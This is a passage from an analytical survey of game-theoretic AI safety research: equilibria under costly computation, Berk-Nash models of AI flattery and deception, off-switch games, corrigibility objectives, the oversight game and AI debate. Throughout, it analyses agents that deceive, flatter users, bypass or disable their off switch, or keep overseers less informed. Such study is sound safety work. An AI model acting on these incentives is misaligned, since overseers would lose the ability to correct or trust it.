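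PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, so the only difficulty is finding it. The search is like looking for a dead end in an enormous building with one-way corridors, where every room has at most one way in and one way out. A visitor who starts in a room with an exit but no entrance and follows the corridors can never return to an earlier room, so they must eventually reach a dead end. A short program can compute where each corridor leads, but the number of rooms may be exponential in the length of the program, and nobody knows a general method that is sure to find a dead end quickly. PPAD contains the problems that translate efficiently into this search. A fast method for finding equilibria would solve all of them quickly, and as with PSPACE-complete planning, most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

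This is a worst-case result. When two players have exactly opposed interests, for example, standard methods find an equilibrium efficiently if the list of actions is short. But anyone relying on a guarantee that applies only in equilibrium cannot assume that the players will reach one in a reasonable time.

Language models make the problem harder because a strategy covers every possible prompt and conversation. Wang and colleagues simplify it by letting each model choose only how much weight to give the opinions of different groups of people. When they apply this to social media, each account's payoff rises with attention and consistency and falls as it resembles the other accounts. They can then solve linear equations to find an equilibrium in which every account gives some weight to every group, if one exists. They also find equilibria in which every model ignores some group. These equilibria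 only rule out gains from switching to another mixture of groups, so a model might still gain by writing something that no such mixture would produce.

### When computation has a cost

A player may also decide that working out its payoffs is not worth the effort. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, give the example of someone who wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. Without a computer, many people would pass on all but the simplest numbers. In their framework, players choose algorithms instead of actions, and their utility depends on both the result and the resources the algorithm uses.

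Suppose one batch in ten on the server contains irreplaceable records. Deleting a batch without checking it is worth 7 on average, and compressing it is worth 6. If the agent checks first, it can delete the safe batches and compress the others, for an average of 9.6, which is 2.6 more than deleting unchecked. If checking uses resources worth more than that, the best algorithm deletes every batch unchecked, so an agent that makes no mistakes by its own objective still destroys irreplaceable records in one batch out of ten.

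A game can have no equilibrium when computation reduces players' payoffs. The example in *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) and *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) is rock-paper-scissors. Suppose randomising reduces a player's payoff by a small amount c, while playing the same move every time does not. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move earns at least as much as randomising does before c is subtracted, so nobody randomises in equilibrium. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one of them could do better by switching to the move that beats the other's, so that isn't an equilibrium either.

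There may be no equilibrium even if every constant-time algorithm is free, including those that toss coins, because a computer that tosses fair coins cannot choose among three moves with exactly equal probability in any fixed number of tosses. But *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) reports that an equilibrium always exists if randomisation is free and the relevant probabilities are computable.

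*Algorithmic Rationality* adds that there is always an ε-approximate equilibrium for some ε. This alone is a weak assurance, because when payoffs are bounded, any set of strategies qualifies if ε is large enough. It is more useful in rock-paper-scissors. If both players choose each move with equal probability, neither can gain more than the c saved by not randomising, so their strategies are close to an equilibrium when c is small.

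### Choosing with some randomness

Quantal response describes a player that usually chooses better actions over worse ones, but makes mistakes. In the most common version, the probability of choosing action a is proportional to exp(λV(a)), where V(a) is the action's estimated value and λ measures how sensitive the player is to differences in value. At λ = 0 the player chooses uniformly at random, and as λ increases it comes closer to always choosing the action with the highest estimated value.

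With the true values on the server and λ = 0.1, the agent compresses the files 51% of the time, asks 46% of the time and deletes them 4% of the time. At λ = 1 it almost never deletes them. With n actions, the average loss from this randomness is at most ln(n)/λ.

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey defined the corresponding equilibrium in 1995, in which every player responds in this way to the others' actual behaviour. For the two reviewers, reporting is always worth 0.1 more than silence. At λ = 1, each reports only 52% of the time, both stay silent 23% of the time, and the company's average payoff falls from 6 to about 0.1. That payoff rises steadily with λ, but players must be very sensitive to choose reliably between options with similar payoffs. For each reviewer to report 99% of the time, λ would have to be about 46.

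In this model, mistakes that greatly reduce a player's payoff are rare, which is reasonable only if the player can recognise those mistakes. A server agent that sees only the visible rewards deletes the files 98% of the time at λ = 1, and more often at higher λ.

### Learning from the wrong model

Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced Berk-Nash equilibrium in 2016 to describe players who stay mistaken no matter how much they learn. Such a player can consider only certain models of the world, and all of them may be wrong. It adopts the model that best fits the data its own behaviour produces, then takes the action that is best under that model. The action is an equilibrium if the resulting data lead the player to keep choosing it.

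*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to explain why AI systems flatter their users. In its example, an AI seeking approval can either agree with a user's mistaken belief or correct it. The AI assumes that the approval rates of the two responses add up to 1, so if flattery succeeds 60% of the time, it expects honesty to succeed 40% of the time.

Suppose the true approval rates are 60% for flattery and 90% for honesty. An AI that always flatters sees 60% approval, concludes that honesty would earn 40%, and continues to flatter. An AI that is always honest sees 90% approval and stays honest. An AI that mixes the two moves towards flattery only if more than 80% of its responses are already flattering. An AI with a correct model would choose honesty in all of these cases. The AI that always flatters underrates honesty by 50 percentage points, far more than half the 30-point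 margin between the true rates, and it never discovers the error because it never tries honesty.

| Approval rate for honesty | Approval rate for flattery | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| above half | below half | honest |
| below half | above half | flattering |
| above half | above half | either, depending on how it starts |
| below half | below half | alternates between the two |

In this model, an AI learns to be honest only if honesty succeeds more than half the time and flattery less than half, so rewarding honesty more than flattery is not enough. This threshold depends on the assumption that the two success rates add up to 1. An AI that tracked each rate separately would learn to be honest whenever honesty earned more, as long as it sometimes tried both.

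Xu and colleagues model deception by an AI that can believe only certain values for the probability of getting caught. Successful deception is worth 100, getting caught is worth -100, and honesty is worth 10, so deception is the better choice only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. An AI that cannot believe the chance is above 10% will keep deceiving however often it gets caught, and one that cannot believe it is below 90% will stay honest even if nobody is checking. If the AI can believe anything from 10% to 60%, and the true risk is above 45%, honesty is an equilibrium but a fragile one, because an honest AI never tests the risk and so could come to believe that deception is safe.

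The experiments tested these predictions on six language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano, in more than 30,000 trials. Each run lasted 50 steps, and the models saw the results of their ten most recent choices. In the flattery experiment, models were reliably honest in the region where the theory predicts honesty, and switched most often when both approval rates were low. In the deception experiment, models in the overconfident condition deceived almost every time, even when the chance of getting caught was close to 100%, while models in the pessimistic condition almost never deceived, even when that chance was zero.

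The deception results are weaker evidence than they appear. The experimenters created the overconfident and pessimistic conditions with written instructions to the models, so a model might simply have been following its instructions. The experiments don't show whether ordinary training produces beliefs this rigid. The pessimistic AI is honest only because it greatly overestimates the risk, so a more accurate estimate could make it deceive.

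### Agents that can predict each other

The idealised agents in the previous section have a different problem with other players. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so its hypotheses do not include an environment containing a second AIXI.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed reflective oracles to remove this obstacle. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers whether a program, which may itself consult the oracle, will output 1 with probability above a given number p. The oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p, which avoids a paradox when programs ask about themselves. For example, a program could ask whether it will output 1 more than half the time, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time,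 so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point argument similar to Nash's to prove that reflective oracles exist. Players who use the oracle to compare their expected payoffs play a Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium of a finite game corresponds to some reflective oracle. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein extended the approach to agents that begin without knowing their environment or each other's strategies. They showed that agents using one learning method eventually play an approximate equilibrium.

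Nobody can build a reflective oracle, because no program can compute its answers. If a program could, another program could calculate the oracle's likely answer about it and do the opposite. A limit-computable version exists, but as with AIXI, nobody could tell when its guesses had become accurate. The theory also assumes that all the players consult the same oracle, which in effect selects an equilibrium for them. AI systems from different companies would each have their own approximation, so they would not have this help in coordinating.

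### Competition between AI designers

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Alice chooses an action whose value depends on facts she doesn't fully know, and she consults AI models that have relevant information. Each model's designer first commits to a rule for how the model will converse. Alice sees these rules, talks to all the models and then acts. Each designer has its own utility function, which also depends on her action. All utilities lie between 0 and 1.

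The main assumption is that some weighted average of the designers' utilities, plus a constant, is within m of Alice's utility for every action and every state of the world. She doesn't need to know the weights. For example, a doctor might consult models built to promote good treatment for patients but also to favour their sponsors' drugs. If every drug company has a model, the biases can cancel out in the average.

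The exact result guarantees that in every equilibrium among the designers, Alice gets at least as much as a perfectly aligned model would give her, minus 2m. If one designer switched to the rule an aligned model would use, Alice would do at least as well as with an aligned model, because she could ignore the other designers' models. The designer would not gain by switching, since the original rules were an equilibrium. If the outcome would be the same whichever designer switched, then no designer prefers that outcome to the equilibrium, so it scores no higher on any weighted average of their utilities. One such average is within m of Alice's utility, so the new outcome can be better for her by at most 2m.

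The proof also works for designers who cannot compute their payoffs exactly. If each could gain up to h by switching, the weighted average could rise by at most h, and Alice would lose at most 2m + h. If the designers' estimates are within e of the truth, h is at most 2e, so she would lose at most 2m + 2e. An approximate equilibrium is good enough because Alice's utility is close to an average of what the designers are maximising, which was not true of the company in the reviewers' game.

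The designers have to take account of one another. In one example, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer advise a judge whose utility is the sum of theirs, and the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. If each adviser plans as if the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing and the lawyer presents half of the guilty defendants as innocent. The judge then gets 5/3 on average, compared with 2 if she knew the truth. The prosecutor could have doubled his payoff by revealing everything.

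Errors on Alice's side are more serious. The exact result requires the outcome to be the same whichever designer switches. This is true if an aligned model could lead her to exactly the best action, for example by telling her everything it knows. If she learns only roughly what each action is worth, her beliefs may depend slightly on who switched. When two actions look almost equally good to her, that slight difference can change which one she takes, and the designers may care a great deal about the choice.

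The second result deals with this by having Alice choose by quantal response, so that a small change in her beliefs only slightly changes the probability of each action. She must also report her current estimates honestly in every round of conversation. Another condition is that her information and the models' information must be substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Compared with the best she could do with everyone's information, her loss is then at most the sum of three terms:

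- Alignment error is 2m, as before.
- Estimation error is 20x + 3δ + exp(40λx) − 1, where x = (3n/Kδ)^(1/6), n is the number of actions, K is the number of rounds of conversation, and δ is the permitted probability that the conversation fails to reach agreement.
- The quantal gap is ln(n)/λ.

Raising λ reduces the quantal gap but increases the estimation error exponentially, because a more sensitive Alice reacts more strongly to small differences in her beliefs. With two actions and a million rounds, the estimation term is above 4 for every choice of δ, although Alice's utility can never exceed 1. Even if m is zero, the bound guarantees nothing until the conversation has lasted more than ten quadrillion rounds. Alice's actual loss could be far smaller than these upper limits, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is.

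A third version avoids most of these conditions. Alice evaluates all the models in advance and uses only the one that is best for her. If any designer switched to the ideal rule, she would choose that designer's model, and the outcome would be the same whichever designer switched. She again gets what an aligned model could give her, minus 2m. Even if her rating of each model is off by up to r, she could overlook the ideal rule only if her chosen model was within 2r of it, so her loss is at most the larger of 2m and 2r. She must still use the chosen model as well as possible.

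All three results depend on m being small. If each model's utility function equals Alice's plus independent random errors that average to zero, using enough models will make m small. With ten actions and ten states of the world, about 415 models would bring m down to 0.1 with 95% probability. But models trained on similar data probably share many errors, which averaging does not remove.

The experiments test whether combinations of models fit a person better than any single model does. In one, GPT-4.1-mini scored 1,000 ethical scenarios with one prompt representing the user and 100 rephrasings of it representing imperfect AI models. The best weighted combination of the rephrasings had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single rephrasing. When similar combinations predicted people's average film ratings, the reduction was 71% to 75%. An unweighted average did worse than the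 best single version on films, so the weights matter. On real opinion surveys, combinations of up to nine language models also fitted individual respondents better than the best single model.

These results only partly support the assumption. The theorems require the combination to be close to Alice's utility for every action and state, but the experiments measured average error. The average error can halve while the error for the one action that matters remains large.

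Other experiments directly computed the equilibria of the third version in games with at most six designers. Alice's utility never fell below the theoretical bound, though it sometimes equaled it. In most cases, adding a second designer helped her significantly. When the designers took turns improving their offers, about a quarter of the groups in the film example reached a better result for her than the worst equilibrium. These games were small enough for a computer to list every relevant equilibrium, but *Emergent Alignment via Competition* acknowledges that equilibria are hard to compute in realistic games and calls for protocols that do not depend on "computationally implausible behavior".

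## Will an agent that cannot work out what people want still accept correction?

Alice's only protection was to choose well among the answers the models gave her. A person who supervises an AI agent may also be able to switch it off before it does harm. This helps only if the agent lets her, and an agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. One proposed remedy relies on the agent being unsure what people want. If it knows that they understand this better than it does, it has a reason to let them correct it.

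### The off-switch game

In an assistance game, a person and an agent share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The agent starts with a probability for each reward function she might have and updates these probabilities by watching what she does.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a very small assistance game. A robot is considering a single action whose value to a human, U, it does not know. It can bypass its off switch and act at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to permit it or switch the robot off.

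Suppose the human always decides correctly. She permits the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting brings U or 0, whichever is larger. That amount is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same must be true of the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the expected value of the better option between acting and switching off. The robot therefore never loses by waiting, and it gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

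Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The table compares an agent that knows these probabilities with an overconfident agent that puts the chance of harm at 0.1.

| | Calibrated agent | Overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of harm | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Value of acting | −2 | 7 |
| Value of switching off | 0 | 0 |
| Value of waiting | 6 | 9 |
| Value of waiting at a cost of 3 | 3 | 6 |

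The overconfident agent overrates acting by 9, which is more than the gap of 8 between the true values of waiting and acting. It still waits, because it overrates waiting too. When waiting carries no penalty and the human is reliable, the agent needs almost no competence for the result to hold, beyond recognising that the human knows better.

The agent must also understand that her decision depends on U. If it thinks the off switch triggers at random, waiting is a gamble between U and 0, which can never beat the better of the other two options.

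Planning is trivial in this game because the agent only compares three numbers, but assistance games with many steps are much harder. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) cites a proof by Alan Fern and colleagues that choosing the best action for a person with a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable result. It also mentions AssistanceZero, a 2025 system that helps effectively in the video game Minecraft when the person could have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. But the proof that waiting is best assumes exact expected values, which such a system can only approximate.

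### When waiting has a cost

The last row of the table shows what happens if waiting lowers the payoff by 3, perhaps because the human is busy. The calibrated agent still waits, since 3 is better than 0. The overconfident agent expects 6 from waiting and 7 from acting, so it acts. The true value of acting is −2, so the overconfident agent's regret is 5.

If p is the agent's estimated chance of harm, waiting improves on acting by 20p, the harm the human would prevent, and on switching off by 10(1 − p), the benefit she would allow. Waiting also loses 3, so the agent waits only if both amounts exceed 3, which requires p to be between 0.15 and 0.7. The true probability is 0.4, so there is now a competence threshold, and an agent that underestimates the risk by more than 0.25 acts without waiting. If it overestimates the risk by more than 0.3, it switches itself off, which is harmless but forgoes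 the benefit of asking. The range narrows as the loss from waiting grows, and above 6⅔ waiting is not worthwhile for any p.

Human error has a similar effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

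They model a fallible adult with the same kind of quantal response that Alice used. She permits an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. At β = 10, she permits the good action in the example 73% of the time and the harmful one 12% of the time. The calibrated agent then values waiting at about 3.4 and still waits. The overconfident agent values waiting at about 6.3 and acting at 7, so it bypasses the switch even though waiting carries no penalty.

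For an agent whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human permits an action worth U, and π′(U) is the rate at which that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrules what the agent would have done alone. The right-hand term is the agent's expected loss if she overruled it at random. The left-hand term is the benefit of her knowledge, which is large when the agent is very uncertain and her decisions follow the true value closely. That benefit disappears as σ shrinks to zero, so an agent that is certain about U defers only to a human who never makes a mistake.

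Real beliefs and errors rarely take such simple forms. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Tobias Wängberg and colleagues, covers any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers who try to ensure deference by making an agent extremely unsure of everything may make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it more likely to defer but less useful, and the loss of value was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

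Smitha Milli and colleagues studied the same trade-off in 2017. They showed that when people sometimes give orders that conflict with their own preferences, an agent that infers those preferences can do better than one that obeys every order. But this advantage depends on a good model of the person, and the agent performs worse if its model leaves out something they care about. They suggested that agents should decide intelligently when to obey, but err on the side of obedience.

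### When the agent knows things the human does not

In the original game, the human knows exactly what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a human wants to delete some files, and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her AI assistant has some code for the job, and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs for both of them:

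| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0, running the code has an average payoff of −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, the average is 2, so she agrees. Their average payoff overall is 1.

The human and the assistant can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only when the code is modern. Running legacy code brings 1 on average. When the assistant asks, the human can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. Overall they get 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does as well. So an assistant with exactly the human's goals, working with a perfectly rational human, sometimes bypasses the off switch.

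This problem disappears if the assistant can tell her which code it has. They then run the code only when it is compatible, for an average of 2, and the assistant can always wait for her decision. In general, if one player knows everything the other knows, that player can make every decision without loss.

Partial improvements in information can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the full number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. The extra information lets them avoid the worst combination, but only if the assistant asks less often. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which giving the assistant one extra message to send changes it from always waiting to almost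 never waiting.

These results still depend on both players finding the best pair of strategies, which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Garber and colleagues therefore also consider a human who decides only from her own observations and infers nothing from the fact that the assistant asked. The assistant's best response to her is easy to compute, but making her better informed can then lower their shared payoff, which could give the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

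In these examples, the human benefits when the assistant acts alone, but only because it knows the payoffs exactly. Suppose legacy code on version 2.0 destroys valuable records and is worth −20, while the assistant believes it is worth −1. The strategy it considers optimal now yields −3 on average. If it had always waited, the human could have refused every time and got 0. When the assistant acts alone, she cannot correct mistakes it does not know it is making.

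### When the agent has finished learning

Deference that comes from uncertainty may not last. In the earlier example, waiting is better than acting by 20p, and this advantage shrinks as the agent becomes surer that the action is good. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the agent has learned all it can about the human's values, asking her has no benefit, so even a small drawback to asking or a small chance that she is wrong is enough to make the agent stop asking.

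The agent might also prefer to learn about U in some other way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game. If there are other sources, the agent could disable its off switch, gather the information, and then decide. In the example, the calibrated agent expects 3 from waiting, after subtracting 3 for the wait. If it could instead learn the truth from the company's archives and lose only 1 by doing so, it would expect 5, so it would disable the switch and read them.

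Ignoring correction does no harm if the agent has learned the right values, since it will act only when the human would have agreed. An agent that is confident but wrong is dangerous, and Ryan Carey argued in 2018 that programming errors could easily produce one. In his scenarios, a mistake in the set of reward functions the agent considers possible removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

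For example, suppose a flawed prior leads the agent to put the probability of harm at 1 in 1,000, and it knows that the human makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. If she presses the switch, the agent's estimate of the probability of harm rises only to about 2%, because a human mistake is a much more likely explanation. It still values the action at more than 9. The agent can work this out in advance, so it expects about 9.5 from waiting and 10 from acting, and it acts without giving her the chance to press the switch. If the agent doesn't consider harm possible, nothing she does can change its mind.

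An agent in this position has a large evaluation error, which is the kind of error the off switch was supposed to protect people from. More computation would not help, because the agent already draws the right conclusions from its premises. Carey suggested looking for systems whose obedience depends on something simpler than an entire model of human values, such as one small, verified component working correctly.

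### Rewarding deference directly

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent that values deference for its own sake. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi's agent maximises a weighted sum of five objectives, ranked by priority. He keeps the list short partly because his earlier work found that agreeing on many objectives takes a lot of resources. The weights in this table are illustrative, with the task reward limited to between −1 and 1.

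| Objective | Possible scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for permission | −1 or 1 | 34 |
| Keep the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 20 |
| Say only true things | −1 or 1 | 17 |
| Avoid changes that close off other options | −1 to 0 | 12 |
| Do the task well | −1 to 1 | 1 |

The agent gets the low score for deference if it acts without permission or switches itself off. To measure how much an action closes off other options, it compares how well it could achieve various other goals before and after the action. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the lower objectives can make up for a failure on a higher one. If the agent waits instead of acting alone, it gains 2 × 34 = 68 from deference. In the worst case it loses 34 from truthfulness, 12 from its effect on other options and 2 from the task, which leaves a net gain of at least 20. Telling the truth instead of lying also yields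 a net gain of at least 20. Choosing an action that keeps options open over one that closes them off yields at least 10, if the latter incurs the full penalty of 1.

An agent without errors therefore always waits, tells the truth and avoids high-impact actions, whatever it believes about human values. Its deference does not depend on uncertainty, so it does not weaken as the agent learns. It also persists under the differences in information that Garber and colleagues studied.

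Nayebi then allows for errors. Let e be the largest error in the agent's estimate of the weighted sum, and let h be its planning error. If the agent acts or switches itself off without permission with probability P, it gives up at least 20P compared with waiting. An agent whose policy is nearly optimal cannot give up much, so P must be small. Adding up the possible failures gives

probability of failure ≤ C(h + 4e),

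where C is the sum of one over each of the three minimum gains. In the example, C = 1/20 + 1/20 + 1/10 = 0.2, so if e and h are both 0.05, the probability of failure is at most 5%. (If h measures the planner's shortfall by its own estimates, the regret bound of 2e + h gives a slightly better result, with 2e in place of 4e.)

These errors are smaller than they look, because e applies to the weighted sum. An error of 0.01 in the score for deference changes the sum by 0.34. If each of the five scores can be wrong by the same amount, each must be accurate to within about 0.0007 to keep the probability of failure below 5%, even with perfect planning. Making all the weights ten times larger doesn't help, because it also multiplies the errors by ten.

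The abstract describes e as a mean-squared error, which machine learning usually minimises, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible situation. A low average error is therefore not enough, as with the combinations of models that Alice might consult. The theorem also assumes a policy within h of the best possible one, but gives no method for finding it.

Even a perfect agent of this kind can do harm if its overseer is careless. In one of Nayebi's examples, an action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The agent waits for permission, gets it, and makes her worse off. To guarantee that she benefits on average, Nayebi assumes that switching off does no harm on average, and that she stops the agent whenever stopping looks better given the information she has. But the agent chooses what to tell her. Its messages must be truthful, and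 among truthful messages that are equally good for its other safety objectives, it picks the one that best serves the task. If it does not know that the records are valuable, it could truthfully report how much space deletion would free without mentioning them.

Nayebi extends the theorem to agents that act repeatedly and can create other agents, which must inherit the same five objectives, but extra conditions make this version much weaker. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Breaking a rule now might bring benefits on every later step, so each of the three minimum gains must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights. This is possible only if γ is below 1/9, although Nayebi says that suitable weights exist for γ below about 1/3. The minimum gain for avoiding high impact is at most that objective's own weight, and the three objectives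 above it all have larger weights, so the sum is more than four times that weight. An agent with γ below 1/9 would care very little about anything beyond the next step. For less short-sighted agents, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, which would have to limit later benefits without also shrinking the minimum gains.

The bound also grows quickly with the number of steps, because a nearly optimal planner has little reason to avoid a violation so far in the future that it hardly affects the discounted total. At γ = 0.05, the bound for five steps includes a factor of about 168,000. The corresponding guarantee that the human benefits requires every safe step to be worth at least the maximum task reward, and if a step is worth exactly that much, the guarantee permits no error. This result therefore gives no assurance for an agent that makes errors over many steps.

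Nayebi suggests ways to estimate all five scores in language models, such as checking factual accuracy to estimate truthfulness. He presents no experiments showing that the estimates would be accurate enough, and he describes collecting enough data as an ordinary machine-learning problem. An attacker could also change the agent's objectives. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every modified agent, whether it will ever break the rules, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

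### Learning when to ask

An agent that always asks for oversight may not be useful. *The Oversight Game* addresses this by letting an existing AI agent choose, at each step, whether to carry out its planned action or ask for oversight. At the same time, a human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. If the AI asks and she has chosen to oversee, she can replace the action or shut the system down. She can't override an AI that acts without asking, so her safety depends on whether it asks.

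Overman and Bayati's main theorem applies to potential games. In these games, when a player changes its own strategy, its expected payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ, a single function of both players' strategies. The human's payoff is therefore Φ plus a term that depends only on what the AI does. They assume that this term does not fall when the AI acts instead of asking. If the AI gains by acting in some situation where it used to ask, Φ must rise, so the human cannot be worse off.

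The theorem requires less planning from the AI than Nayebi's does. The AI only has to judge correctly whether a particular change would increase its payoff, not find the best strategy. But the theorem makes strong assumptions about rewards. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, and then the conclusion follows immediately because anything that benefits one benefits the other equally.

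A more useful version allows the rewards to differ. Suppose each player's reward on each step is a shared amount plus a private amount of at most κ in either direction. Over the whole discounted future, the private amounts add up to at most κ/(1 − γ) for each player, so the two players' total payoffs for any pair of strategies differ by at most 2κ/(1 − γ). One can treat the AI's payoff as an estimate of the human's with an error of that size. By the 2e bound, a change that benefits the AI can cost the human at most

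4κ/(1 − γ).

With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 4, which is the most that four steps can be worth if each is worth at most 1. The same argument works for any two strategies, so a long series of changes that each benefit the AI cannot make her lose more than this in total. If the AI can only estimate its own payoff to within e, her possible loss rises by 2e.

This guarantee weakens gradually as κ grows, but it is useful only when κ is small. For a server agent that sees only the visible reward, the two rewards for deletion differ by 30. κ must then be at least 15, so the bound allows a loss of at least 60, more than the company could lose on any of the three options.

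Overman and Bayati also propose a shared reward that designers can specify without knowing the AI's original objective. It gives a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. They prove that if some pair of strategies is completely safe, the safe pair with the least oversight is an equilibrium, as long as neither player considers changes that would make the pair unsafe. If each of the human's corrections reduces long-run performance on the task by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). Designers still have to list the unsafe actions in every situation, which is difficult if they do not know which files matter.

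The game can also have unsafe equilibria. In one experiment, the penalty is 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. At a single dangerous step, the players lose 0.2 if the AI asks and the human oversees, and 50 if the AI acts and the human trusts it. Neither player can reduce the loss of 50 alone, because asking a human who is not overseeing adds another 0.1, and so does overseeing an AI that does not ask. The main theorem still holds here, because acting is better for both players than asking a human who is not overseeing. The standard learning method for these games is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, but not necessarily the safe one.

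In the experiments, the players learned to cooperate. One experiment used a simulated grid in which an AI had learned an efficient route before the experimenters added lava. The simulated human knew nothing about the AI's destination and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After 2,500 rounds of training, the rate of safety violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the players eventually used oversight on 28% of steps.

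The other experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant has unclear instructions, such as a request to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the AI and the human. On 30 scenarios held back from training, the AI asked 99.4% of the time at risky steps and 3.9% of the time at safe ones. The model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

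No people took part, so the experiment does not show how a tired or distracted overseer would behave. The experimenters also marked the risky steps in advance and gave each a probability and severity of harm, which determined the penalties during training. The AI therefore learned to ask at steps where its reward already reflected the danger.

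## Does debate between AI systems reward honesty when neither side can check every claim?

Overman and Bayati could train their two players because someone had already marked the risky steps. An overseer who cannot recognise the risks herself could ask another AI system to look for them, but she would then have to decide which system to believe.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a less knowledgeable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Each debater is rewarded only for winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. They hoped training would favour honesty because, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

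"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first debater points out that her passport won't arrive in time, then changes her mind again when the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. She never has to compare everything about the two places. Each debater answers with the strongest objection it can find, so the debate follows a single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both sides choose as well as possible, the end of that line shows who would win the whole argument.

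### What unlimited debaters can settle

Irving and colleagues model the judge as a fast algorithm, one that can solve problems in P. If the judge checks an answer from a single AI system, it can settle questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With an opponent who replies, the judge can also settle whether there is a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question. If the number of turns can grow with the question's length, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that need limited memory but possibly enormous amounts of time. This is because every PSPACE question can be translated into a chain of alternating "there is" and "for every", and optimal play in a debate evaluates such a chain.

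For example, suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰⁰. One debater states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the opponent says which. The debaters then split that half in the same way, and after 200 rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime.

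But in every round, the opponent has to know which half has the wrong count. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting these primes would take about 10³⁰ steps. An honest debater that cannot do this has to guess, and if it challenges the half with the correct count, there is no mistake left for the judge to find. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have "arbitrary computational power". Irving and colleagues present the theorem only as an analogy, and say that experiments are needed to find out whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

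### Obfuscated arguments

In experiments, human debaters soon found that they could exploit this weakness by splitting a false claim into so many parts that neither side could find the one that was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020).

Suppose a batch on a company's server has 1,024 folders, and one of them contains an irreplaceable record. Two AI systems debate whether the batch is safe to delete. Both know from years of similar batches that there is such a record somewhere in this one, but they cannot explain this to the judge, and there is only time to open a few folders.

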